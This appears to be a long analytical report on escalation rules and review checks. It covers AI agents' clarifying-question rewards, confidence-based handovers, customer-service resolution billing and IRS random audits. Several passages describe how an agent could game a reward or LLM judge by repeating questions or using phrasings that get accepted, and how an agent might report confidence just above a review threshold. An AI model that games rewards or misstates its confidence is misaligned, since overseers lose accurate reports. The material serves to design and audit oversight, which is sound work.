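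On a task with four gaps, a question that finds a gap adds 0.3 to the reward plus a quarter point at the end, or 0.55 in total, and a question that misses subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above 0.1 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. This reward penalizes unnecessary questions much less than Ask-F1 does. An agent that finds all four gaps with fourteen questions gets a reward of 1.2 and an Ask-F1 score of 44%, while one that finds two gaps with two questions and stops gets 1.1 and 67%.

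A generous reward for asking makes sense for a model that rarely asks anything at first. If developers kept training with it for long enough, the agent would probably drift towards asking too much.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. They report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The models also solved more tasks, which is the more convincing result because the training reward didn't depend on solving them.

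A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller than on the kind of task it had trained on. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself.

The model could also have improved by merely learning to ask roughly four specific questions per task, in a style that the judge accepts. That would help on both kinds of task, because both have three to five gaps and the same language model judges the questions in both. Giving the trained model some tasks with no gaps would be a good way to test this, since an agent that detects uncertainty should ask nothing, while one that has learned a habit would go on asking. There are also only 30 test tasks, so a single task moves the success rate by more than three points.

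### Ways to game Ask-F1

Ask-F1 prevents an agent from gaining by asking many irrelevant questions, but as the formula stands, an agent can still gain by repeating the same good question. Scale Labs's claim that Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam" is therefore too strong.

Suppose an agent has asked eight questions and hit two of four gaps. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 33%. It then rephrases one of the two successful questions twelve times. Each version counts as relevant because it is aimed at a real gap, so precision rises to 14 out of 20, or 70%. Recall stays at 50%, but Ask-F1 rises to 58%. The training reward blocks this by subtracting 0.1 for repeats, but the published definition of the score has no such penalty. A developer who trained on Ask-F1 itself could therefore get an agent that repeats its questions.

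The judge is another weak point. Trinh and colleagues checked it against people's labels and found that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant and that it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. They say wrongly accepted questions inflate scores only modestly, which is fair for agents that have never trained against this judge. Training that rewards an agent for every accepted question can reinforce phrasings that get irrelevant questions accepted. This is the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, although it doesn't require the agent to have a plan.

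I would guess most engineers would say the benchmark's most serious weakness is that every task has gaps. Recall isn't defined for a task that has none. In ordinary work, many requests are complete, and for those the agent should ask nothing. Suppose a trained agent asks four questions about every request, and half of an operator's 1,000 requests a month are complete. The benchmark wouldn't show that the operator's staff then have to answer 2,000 pointless questions a month, or that their answers to the useful ones get worse once they start to skim.

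Pu and colleagues built a set of tasks that can detect when agents ask too many questions. They removed information from tasks, then ran agents on the altered versions to see whether the missing information mattered. In some versions, which they call "benign", agents succeed without it, so asking about it is a needless interruption. They found that the tendency to ask too much was among the failings that varied most between models.

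*Asking What Matters* (2026) tries to make the reward harder to game by scoring an agent's questions about software tasks on four things: whether they avoid asking for what the request already says, differ from one another, can be answered by the user, and matter to the task. The four parts carry equal weight, and gaming one can lower another. For example, an agent that learned stock questions any user can answer would lose marks for asking generic ones. The score also penalizes repeated questions, which Ask-F1 allows. But the first three parts are shares of the questions asked, so an agent that asks only one excellent question can get full marks on all three while missing everything else.

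*InfoPO* (2026) identifies a loophole in rewards for gaining information. An agent could ask a vague question such as "Could you tell me more?", get a long reply and earn a large reward without learning the one fact it needs. The ask_human tool prevents this by answering vague questions with "irrelevant question". A real colleague would probably try to help, so an agent that trains with real people has more opportunity to exploit the loophole.

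None of this shows that the model in Scale's experiment gamed anything, and the rise in solved tasks suggests that it mostly didn't. Solved tasks are a useful check on gaming here because they weren't part of the reward.

### Confident mistakes

A well-designed reward still leaves the agent dependent on its estimate of its own chances. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out what happens when that estimate is wrong. In this model, an agent updates its estimate as it works and can hand the job over at any point. It hands over to a stronger AI model, not a person, but the sums are the same. Comparing the cost of handing over now with the cost of finishing alone gives this rule:

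escalate when the estimate is below *q* − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of finishing ÷ cost of an error)

Here *q* is the chance that the helper gets the job right. With a perfect helper, a $5 handover, a $100 error and no work left to do, the threshold is 0.95, as before. If finishing the job would cost another $2, the threshold rises to 0.97, because handing over also saves that $2.

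This rule ignores the value of waiting. An agent that carries on for a little longer may find out that it is doing fine. In Shaikh's simulation, the simple rule handed over 68% of jobs, most of them at the very first step, and 93.4% of the answers were right. A rule that allowed for later evidence handed over only 40% and got 96.0% right. (The simulated helper was equally reliable on easy and hard jobs, which flatters both rules.)

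Shaikh then proves that, for a single decision under the simple rule, the average extra cost from bad estimates is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average size of the mistake in the estimate. If an error costs $100 and the estimate is off by 0.03 on average, bad estimates add no more than $3 per job on average. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimate before they refine the rule. The proof only caps the loss, so it doesn't quite establish that, but the simulation is good evidence for it.

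In the simulation, Shaikh made some of the jobs the agent would get wrong show the same signals as jobs it would get right. When this was done to 30% of the failing jobs, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, so the number of wrong answers nearly tripled. The share of jobs handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, which an operator watching the escalation rate might take as an improvement. No threshold can fix this, because the signals no longer separate these mistakes from successes.

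Good calibration isn't enough either. An agent that is right 62% of the time and gives every job a 62% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which jobs to hand over. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The score gets worse when estimates fail to separate good work from bad, and also when they are too high or too low.

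Shaikh also tested the idea on real models, letting a small coding model hand over to a larger one on 257 short programming tasks. The small model's chance of success was estimated from the probabilities it assigned to each word as it wrote. Given one task the model would solve and one it would fail, the estimate ranked the solvable task higher 76% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable. For part of each answer, the probabilities showed no more uncertainty on average when the model was going wrong than when it was going right. Training can make the estimate less reliable, because a model rewarded for looking confident may stop giving useful signs of doubt.

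The small model handed 37% of the tasks to the larger one, usually about a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% of all tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone. The pair also produced slightly fewer words in total than the small model did alone, because it abandoned failing attempts early. But the larger model's words cost more to produce, so the saving is smaller than it looks. This was one test with one pair of models and a fixed threshold, and it didn't include the rule that allows for later evidence.

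The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. The other 43 would have failed even with perfect decisions about when to ask for help.

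## Customer-service agents measured by how rarely they hand over

Many companies let an AI agent answer customers' questions and pass a conversation to an employee only when the agent can't help. The customer is the subject here, and the employee is the reviewer. Unlike money launderers and card thieves, who want to avoid reviewers, a customer with a problem often wants to reach one. The company saves money when the agent doesn't hand the conversation over, and the vendor that supplies the agent may get paid only for those conversations.

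Companies often judge AI customer-service agents by their *containment rate*, the share of conversations that end without a human. The *resolution rate* is supposed to be the share in which the agent solved the customer's problem. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a buyer's guide from the makers of the agent Fin, warns that the containment rate doesn't separate satisfied customers from those who gave up. A resolution rate has the same weakness if the vendor counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying.

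Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and 700 of them end without a handover to a human. Of those 700 customers, 550 have their problem solved, 100 give up, and 50 email about the same problem a few days later. The containment rate is 70%, although the agent solved only 55% of the problems. If the vendor counts every customer who leaves after an answer as a success, the resolution rate is also 70%.

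The company could raise both rates without improving the agent. If it hid the button for reaching a person and 60 more customers gave up as a result, both rates would rise to 76%, but the agent would still have solved 550 problems.

### What Intercom bills when a customer stops replying

Fin's maker, Intercom, sells customer-service software and charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Whether Intercom bills for a silent customer depends on what happened just before the silence:

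| Last event before the customer goes silent | Result | Billed |
|---|---|---|
| Fin asks a clarifying question | Abandoned | No |
| Fin gives an answer | Assumed resolution | Yes |
| Fin gives an answer that frustrates the customer, and doesn't detect the frustration | Assumed resolution | Yes |
| The customer asks for a person, and Fin first asks for more information | Resolved | Yes |

The last row applies only if the business has switched on a setting that collects information before a handover. It contradicts Sher's general statement that Intercom never bills for a conversation in which the customer explicitly asks for a human. Fin's pricing page for businesses that use another company's helpdesk software doesn't include this exception, and it specifies that the silence must last 24 hours.

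In the example of 1,000 conversations, the bill would be $693 if Fin had given an answer in all 700 contained conversations, or $1.26 for each problem it solved. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but it would still charge for the 50 customers who sent a new email.

The rule also makes a guess more profitable than a question. Suppose 300 customers each send an ambiguous message and leave after Fin's first reply, whatever it is. Intercom can bill $297 for them if Fin guesses what they meant and answers, but nothing if Fin asks what they meant. Benchmarks that reward AI agents for guessing create a similar incentive. The incentive doesn't show that Intercom trains Fin to guess, and a business that noticed a lot of bad guesses might cancel.

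### Why charge this way?

Intercom's *Pricing AI agents* explains that none of the buyers the company interviewed wanted to pay for every conversation, because they would pay even when the AI wasn't useful. Charging for resolutions also puts pressure on Intercom to improve its AI agent, Fin. Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, told Chargebee that the company's costs depend on how often Fin takes part in a conversation, so it loses money on conversations Fin doesn't resolve.

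These are good reasons to charge for results, but they don't explain why a customer's silence should count as a result. One reason is probably that many people who get the answer they wanted never write back to say so. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025), an Intercom customer, reports a second reason, Intercom's worry that a business could avoid the fee by having an employee step in after every correct answer, before its customer confirmed it.

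The rule that prevents this also makes companies pay when their employees step in to correct Fin. bosbeest's company makes photo equipment for theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly produces a queue of annoyed visitors. If an employee saw Fin giving useless instructions and corrected them before the customer asked for a person, Intercom still billed the company for a resolution. The company could avoid the fee by letting the customer try the instructions first. During a server failure, when staff already knew what was wrong, each early reply cost the company about a dollar.

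In May 2025 Intercom announced that it would stop billing when an employee replied after Fin, then retracted the announcement, calling it a mistake (bosbeest, 2025, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, and replies). Another user had suggested a sensible compromise in which businesses could override a resolution and Intercom would investigate any business that did so unusually often.

In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović recounted 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a competitor of Intercom. Outlearn's agent closed 45.9% of them without a human and handed over 5.7%. In the other 48.4%, the customer left. Counting those as successes would raise the resolution rate to as much as 94.3%. Outlearn has an interest in making its rivals' figures look inflated, and nearly a third of the conversations came from one month. The recount still shows how much a resolution rate can depend on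 whether a customer's silence counts as success.

Zendesk, another vendor, adopted a stricter rule in May 2026. After 72 hours without a reply, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent resolved the request. Zendesk charges the business only for conversations that pass and labels the rest "contained".

This should remove some obvious failures, such as an answer to the wrong question. But a language model that reads only the conversation can't detect whether the customer's printer started working afterwards. The vendor's own AI also determines what the business pays for. When Intercom tested a similar idea on buyers, one asked how they could know that "the second AI isn't just agreeing with the first".

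Intercom has since reduced one of its own incentives to avoid handovers. Its *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) announced that the company would also charge when Fin completed a procedure that the business had designed to end with an employee, such as collecting the details of a disputed payment and then passing the case on for confirmation. Intercom still earns nothing when a customer asks for a person or when Fin escalates because the customer seems frustrated, so it still has a financial reason to avoid handovers that depend on Fin recognising mid-conversation that it should stop.

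### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known example of automated customer service. According to CX Dive, it announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer-service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees, according to Finextra. The company's workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, and he hoped to reduce it to 2,000.

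In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began a pilot in which people could log in and answer customers from home. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it hired through outside firms. Siemiatkowski also said customers should know that there would always be a human if they wanted one.

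The reversal was limited. Klarna still wasn't replacing most employees who left, and the AI still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. So the share Klarna had advertised didn't reflect the decline in quality that its chief executive later described.

Klarna also told CX Dive that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. That is better evidence of good service than the share of chats the AI handled, and it seems to conflict with what Siemiatkowski said. Both could be true if the assistant was very good at common questions, such as when a payment is due, and bad at rarer, more complicated ones. Separate figures for simple and complicated problems would help show whether this was the case.

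### Bank customers who can't reach a person

Failing to reach a person about a bank account problem can be expensive. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that all ten of the largest American commercial banks used chatbots. About 37% of the US population had used one in 2022. The bureau cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation compared with a human agent.

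Customers had complained to the bureau of "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One had a credit-card payment due that day and expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept going in circles. Another was trying to dispute a debt with a company where they had no account, but its chatbot kept telling them to log in. If these customers closed the window, a containment rate would count both conversations as successes.

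In the credit-card case, the missed handover mostly hurts the customer, and the lender may even collect the late fee. The bureau raised the possibility that companies deliberately choose automation to increase revenue, since automated systems may be less likely to waive fees, but it did not prove this about any bank.

Complaints show that these failures happen but not how often, because most people who give up on a chatbot presumably don't complain to a regulator. The bureau also cites a survey in which 78% of people who had used a chatbot needed a human after it failed them. That figure seems far too high for people who only want to check a balance.

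Some failures may also be illegal. Banks have legal duties to deal with customers' disputes, and the CFPB warned that a chatbot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words. Chatbots must comply with existing consumer-finance law, and a bank may be liable if its chatbot doesn't. But the CFPB stated in a footnote that its report wasn't intended to impose obligations, so the report didn't itself give customers a right to a human agent.

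### Handing over too much

A company worried about this could penalise its agent for wrong answers but not for handovers. The agent would then do best by handing over every question it isn't certain about.

Suppose an employee's reply costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $50. If the AI agent has a 96% chance of being right, the expected cost of an error is $2, so passing that question to an employee wastes $3. Passing on 500 such questions a month would waste $1,500. Customers who need a person would also wait behind those 500, and some would give up before anyone answered. The CFPB lists unreasonable waits among the obstacles to human help.

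A resolution rate can hide this failure because it depends on which conversations the vendor counts. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* describes a change Intercom made in mid-2026. In her example, a business has 1,000 conversations. Fin is active in 750 of them but gets to answer only 500, largely because the business has told it to escalate certain topics. It resolves 250. Intercom used to divide the 250 by 750, for a resolution rate of 33%, and now divides it by 500, for 50%.

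The new rate is a fairer measure of Fin's answers, since Fin can't resolve a question it isn't allowed to answer. But a business can now raise the rate by escalating difficult topics. Suppose 250 of those 500 conversations are about billing, and Fin resolves only 50 of those 250. If the business sends all billing questions to employees, Fin resolves 200 of the remaining 250 conversations, and its resolution rate rises to 80%. But employees also have to handle the 50 billing questions that Fin could have resolved.

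Intercom also reports an automation rate, the share of all conversations that Fin resolves. In this example it falls from 25% to 20%, which shows the extra work. But it can't show whether customers gave up, because it uses the same definition of a resolution.

The change also makes Fin's figures harder to compare over time. Intercom reported an average resolution rate of 67% for Fin in March 2026, and Fin's buyer's guide lists 76%. If the later 76% figure uses the new method, part of the rise came from leaving out conversations that used to count against Fin.

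### Finding the customers who gave up

The most common check is a repeat-contact rate, the share of customers who return with the same problem. According to Fin's guide, the best single indicator of whether resolutions are real is the share of resolved conversations that customers reopen within 24 hours. That measure misses customers who start a new conversation instead, so Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Intercom to count new conversations too. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026.

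Customers may also return by phone, or by email to a system that Intercom can't track. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked whether any business had measured this. One reply said to match customers' email addresses and phone numbers across systems and look for new contacts within 72 hours and again within seven days. Someone then has to read a sample of these contacts, because some will be about a new problem.

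If an agent wrongly tells customers that a refund will arrive within ten days, few of them will complain in the first three, so a repeat-contact rate measured over three days would miss most of the complaints. Even a rate that counted every repeat contact would leave out people who never return. In the example of 700 contained conversations, it would include the 50 customers who sent an email but not the 100 who gave up.

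A survey can reach those people, but few customers answer one. Fin's guide puts typical response rates at 2% to 8%. Suppose 6% of the 550 customers with solved problems respond, and 2% of the 150 with unsolved ones. The company gets 33 replies from the first group and three from the second, so only 8% of respondents report an unsolved problem, when the true share is 21%. If customers with unsolved problems were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate their share instead. Intercom's alternative is to have AI score every conversation, which avoids the low response rate but again means the vendor's software is used to evaluate the vendor's agent.

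Reading contained conversations has the most direct supporting evidence, although that evidence comes from individual businesses. bosbeest checked 16 conversations that Intercom had marked as resolved and found that Fin had failed to solve nine. Fin had taken part in 40 conversations and solved only seven, so its resolution rate was 17.5% instead of the reported 40%. Another business, with about 2,000 conversations a month, typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling, and it attributed most of those to customers ignoring or disliking a correct answer.

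The gap between the two results is a good reason for each business to do its own check. Photo equipment that breaks down in a crowded theme park is probably harder to support than most software.

A reviewer can't always tell from the conversation whether the agent did what it said. If the agent wrote that it had issued a refund, the customer may have left happy before any money arrived. The business can check its payment records for the refund without waiting for the customer to complain.

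## Ways to check an escalation rule in use

One way to check an escalation rule is to review cases it did not escalate, such as conversations that a business's AI agent closed alone. In *random review*, reviewers examine a random sample of these cases. This takes more of their time than most other checks, but it can find problems that nobody knew to look for.

### Random audits of tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used random review alongside an escalation rule. It can audit only a small share of returns, so a formula scores each one for how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. According to the IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process*, staff screen the highest-scoring returns and audit some of them. Kauls notes in *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit* that the agency withholds the exact formulas from the public. The IRS's threshold, like U.S.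 Bank's, depends on capacity. An IRS manual (2006) defines the cutoff as the lowest score that supplies the number of returns required for audit.

The agency's National Research Program selects returns for audit regardless of their score. It groups returns by characteristics such as income and draws a random sample from each group. These audits go through a return almost line by line, while ordinary audits look at particular issues. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) report that the agency uses the results mainly to update the scoring formula and to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It doesn't use the results of ordinary audits for either purpose, and they would be a poor guide to taxpayers in general because they come mostly from suspicious returns.

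Updating the formula seems to have helped. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* reports that the IRS relied for 14 years on audits of returns from 1988. In 2006 the IRS introduced new formulas built on newer random audits. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters, found that audits of the returns the new formulas selected were becoming more productive, and that taxpayers were agreeing with more of the extra tax. Other changes at the IRS may have contributed, since this is a comparison over time, but few escalation rules have even this much field evidence for their updates.

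Random audits burden honest taxpayers. When Henderson and colleagues simulated choosing returns purely at random, 53% of the audits changed the tax owed by less than $200.

Auditors also miss a lot. The IRS compares its auditors with one another and estimates what the best of them would have found on the same returns. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of underreported individual income tax for 2014–2016 from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. If that is right, auditors missed nearly half of the underreported tax, even while checking almost every line of the returns. The adjustment could be too low, because it can't include anything that every auditor misses, or too high, if the auditors who find the most are sometimes wrong. In a pilot with returns showing more than $30 million of income, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different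 problems than the usual auditors did.

The IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice to test the adjustment, but a card company or a social media platform can give the same cases to two reviewers who work separately. If the first reviewer finds 40 harmful cases and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists, then the second found half of the first reviewer's cases. If the second also found half of the cases the first missed, there are 60 harmful cases in all, ten of which both reviewers missed. The true number is probably higher, because cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other.

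### What happens when the sample shrinks

Random review is easy to cut because its benefits come years later and the people it would have caught don't complain. The research programme audited about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 and 4,000 for 2018, a reduction the IRS attributed to declining resources. For 2020, the programme audited 1,500. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so, other things being equal, an estimate from 1,500 returns is about three times as uncertain as one from 14,200.

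The sample for 2021 was back at 4,000 returns, but the IRS drew only 1,500 of them from across the whole population, with the help of a model that looks for unfamiliar kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large change in tax. Those audits may well bring in more money, but they don't show what is happening among taxpayers who look unlikely to owe anything.

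The estimates are also getting old. The IRS's projection for tax year 2022, a gap of $696 billion, still draws on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. An update due in autumn 2025 was overdue when Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, urged the agency to publish it. The IRS's chief executive had questioned how useful the estimates were. In September 2026, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still used 2022 as the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed.

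CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the number of audit and collection staff fell by almost 10,000 between fiscal year 2024 and January 2026. If people have responded by cheating more, a projection that assumes they behave as they did ten years ago can't show it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials also say that fewer audits may leave the agency without enough results to retrain its selection models when tax law changes.

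### Reviewing for two purposes at once

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could use the same audits to collect tax and to estimate the tax gap. The difficulty is that audits chosen for their high scores over-represent people who owe money. But if the IRS gives every return some chance of an audit and records that chance, it can correct for this:

estimated total = sum, over all reviewed cases, of (amount found ÷ chance of selection)

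An audited return counts once if the IRS was certain to audit it. A return with a one-in-20 chance of being audited counts 20 times, because it also represents 19 similar returns that the IRS didn't audit. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. An operator can use the same formula to estimate the number of missed cases, replacing the amount found in each audit with 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. Like the weighting that researchers tried on card payments, it fails if some cases have no chance of selection, as happens under any fixed threshold.

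Adaptive Bin Sampling first predicts how much extra tax each return would yield. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins, chooses a bin at random with better odds for riskier bins, and then picks a random return from it. A single setting controls how strongly the odds favour risky returns. The designer can also guarantee every bin a minimum chance of being chosen.

They tested this on the random audits for 2006 to 2014, treating the audited taxpayers as the entire population. Each year a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. In the table, bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true value, and spread is the standard deviation of that gap over repeated runs. Three of the methods estimate the total from a model's predictions for every return.

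| Method of choosing and estimating | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, model estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Bonus for uncertain returns, model estimate | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random, model estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
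| The same choices, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for accuracy | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The bin method, which gives every return a known chance of being audited, found 93% to 95% as much tax as always auditing the returns with the highest predictions. The difference was within the margin of error.

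The estimates have low bias but a spread of 24.5%, so they would often be about a quarter too high or too low. In any one year, the biased estimates would usually be closer to the truth. Their typical error, counting both bias and spread, is about 19% for the model that audits only the highest predictions and about 10% for the one that adds some random audits.

Henderson and colleagues nevertheless regard a biased estimate as unacceptable for many public purposes, and there is a good argument for that. Bias may persist over several years, while random errors average out. An operator can also calculate the spread of its estimate from its own sample, but it needs a random sample for comparison to discover the bias. A budget of 600 audits also exaggerates the problem of spread, since four times as many audits would roughly halve it.

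The row for uncertain returns covers a popular alternative, reviewing the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. This led to more audits of people with high incomes but didn't bring in more tax, and it barely reduced the bias.

The experiment replayed old audits, so taxpayers could not react to the new method. Henderson and colleagues said the IRS was using this and related research to improve how it selects audits, but the results in the table don't come from a live system.

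### How many cases to review

Reviewers who find no harmful cases in a random sample can still estimate an upper limit on how common such cases are. If a fraction *p* of the cases are harmful, the chance that *n* random reviews will all be clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the upper 95% bound on the harmful fraction is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean reviews, for example, the operator can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the cases are harmful. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful cases, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

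Judging a threshold takes far fewer reviews than measuring total harm. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of harm is above 5%. If reviewers check 60 cases just below the threshold and find no harm, that is enough to suggest that the rate there is below 5%. But an operator would need to check about 1,500 unreviewed card payments, and find no fraud, to show that fewer than 0.2% are fraudulent.

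In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the subjects of 80 harmful cases learned to score below 70. That left 9,580 unescalated cases, 120 of them harmful. A uniform random sample of 500 of these would find about six harmful cases on average. Scaling six up to all 9,580 gives an estimate of 115 missed harmful cases, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 250. The sample would cost $2,500, more than the $2,100 the operator spends on reviewing its 420 escalated cases.

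Suppose that 1,000 of the unescalated cases scored just under 70, and that they include 100 of the 120 harmful ones. Reviewing a sample of 200 from this band should find about 20 harmful cases. The review would cost $1,000 and prevent $2,000 of harm, so below-threshold testing pays for itself. It would also show that about one case in ten in the band is harmful, which is twice the rate needed to justify a review, so the operator should lower the threshold.

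Sampling from the band works less well when subjects get their scores well below it. If 60 of the 100 did so, a sample of 200 from the band would contain only eight or nine harmful cases, or about 4%, and the operator might reasonably conclude that the threshold was fine. A uniform sample of 500 would still contain about six, because the number of missed cases hasn't changed.

An operator therefore needs to sample both the band and the cases below it. With the same 500 reviews and the subjects back in the band, it could check 200 of the 1,000 cases there and 300 of the other 8,580. To estimate the total, it would count each harmful case in the first sample five times and each one in the second about 29 times. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 46 missed cases to about 30. About half the time, the second sample will contain no harmful cases, and the operator still won't be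 able to rule out as many as 86 among the low scores.

Subjects can't escape a random draw by changing their scores, but they can disguise a case well enough to fool the reviewer too. The operator has more ways to undermine the check. It can make the sample too small to reveal anything, leave out an awkward category, or draw a new sample when it dislikes the first. Having someone outside the team make and record the draw guards against redrawing. Reviewers may also skim cases they know were picked at random, so it makes sense to mix these into the ordinary queue without a label.

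### Testing for a pile-up

A *bunching test* compares the number of cases just under a threshold with the number expected from a smooth curve through the counts at neighbouring scores. It detects subjects who have shifted their scores just far enough to avoid review. It needs no reviewers or labels, so an operator can run it every day at almost no cost.

If 20 cases normally fall at each score, random variation will usually keep the count between 11 and 29. The 220 cases at 69 in the earlier example hardly need a test. A count of 30 might be due to chance, and an analyst who checked all hundred scores would probably find a couple like it, so the analyst should decide in advance to test the scores next to the threshold. The same test works on an AI agent that must ask for help whenever its confidence is below 95%. If the agent reports 96% far more often than 94% or 98%, somebody should look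 at its answers.

Emmanuel Saez's *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (2010) found that American taxpayers bunched at the income where a credit for low earners first reaches its maximum. The bunching was among the self-employed, whose earnings no employer reports to the IRS. This shows that the test can work on real data as well as in a model, although the example concerns a tax credit rather than a rule for human review.

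A pile-up can have innocent causes, such as round numbers or common prices. An operator can check by moving the threshold. If the pile-up moves too, subjects were responding to the threshold. If it stays where it was, it probably reflects ordinary behaviour.

Subjects who know about the test can scatter their scores instead of all stopping at 69. In the earlier model, a subject at 75 can reach 69 for $144 but would have to pay $900 to reach 60, which is twice what avoiding review is worth. The test therefore helps even when everyone knows about it, because avoiding it makes evasion more expensive. It does little against subjects who can lower their scores cheaply, and nothing against an operator that has raised its own threshold.

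### Drift statistics

Lenders often monitor credit scores with a single number, the *population stability index*. The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band when the operator set the threshold (*e*) with the share now (*a*):

index = sum, over all bands, of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

The index is zero if the shares haven't changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value under 0.1 needs no action and a value over 0.25 means a large change. These cut-offs don't depend on how serious a missed case would be.

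The index is poor at detecting evasion by a small group. When the 80 harmful cases dropped below the threshold of 70, the share of cases above it fell from 5% to 4.2%, and the share in the band just below it rose from 9.2% to 10%. The index for this change is about 0.002, one-fiftieth of the usual alarm level, even though missed cases tripled. Even if the share above the threshold doubled from 5% to 10%, an index with one band on each side of the threshold would reach only 0.04. An operator should therefore watch the cases near the threshold separately.

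The index is suited to detecting broader changes, such as a new payment app or a fault that leaves one field blank in every record. It needs no labels, but it can't distinguish a change in customers from a change in the model. An operator can check whether the model has changed by rescoring a fixed set of old cases every week. If those scores move, it has. This check is worth doing for any score that an operator buys from another company. Help Net Security mentions research in which scores from the same toxicity-detection service varied significantly over time.

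An operator can get a reassuring index by choosing wide bands or by replacing the baseline too often. If the operator compares each month only with the month before, a slow change may never set off the alarm, even when it adds up to a large one over two years.

### Calibration on fresh labels

The distribution of scores can stay the same while the rate of harm at a given score changes. To detect this, the operator has to group recently reviewed cases by score and compare the predicted rate of harm with the rate that reviewers found. If a model gives 200 cases a 5% chance of harm each, reviewers should find about ten harmful ones. If they find 20, the score has started to understate the risk, and the operator has been using the wrong threshold.

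The labels must include cases that the rule didn't escalate, or the check will cover only one side of the threshold. The random and near-threshold samples can supply these cases, so the check adds little work beyond the random review. Reviewers shouldn't see the score before they label a case. A reviewer who sees a score of 92 may expect harm and judge the case more harshly, which would make the score look better calibrated than it is.

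The updated tax formulas are real-world evidence for using fresh labels, but the IRS hasn't done so everywhere. GAO reviewed the system that selects returns claiming refundable tax credits and found that some of its risk scores dated from 2001. Without recent labels, the IRS can't know whether those scores are still accurate.

An operator can get a good result on a calibration test by running it over the whole range of scores, where the many easy cases will hide errors near the threshold. It can also pass the test by recalibrating only on reviewed cases.

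### Seeded test cases

An operator can also plant cases with known answers among the real ones. If it plants 100 harmful cases, the system escalates 83 and reviewers recognise 75 of those, then the rule missed 17 and the reviewers missed eight. It is difficult to separate the two kinds of failure with natural cases. Planting cases also saves effort when harm is rare. In the example of 10,000 cases, 2% are harmful, so reviewers would have to examine about 5,000 random cases to come across 100 harmful ones.

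Airports use a version of this on their security staff. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, and the software records whether the screener notices. The benchmark that removed facts from programming tasks tests AI agents in a similar way in a laboratory. A company could add test requests to live work, a few with a fact missing and a few complete, to catch agents that ask too little or too much. Testing on live work is still mostly a proposal.

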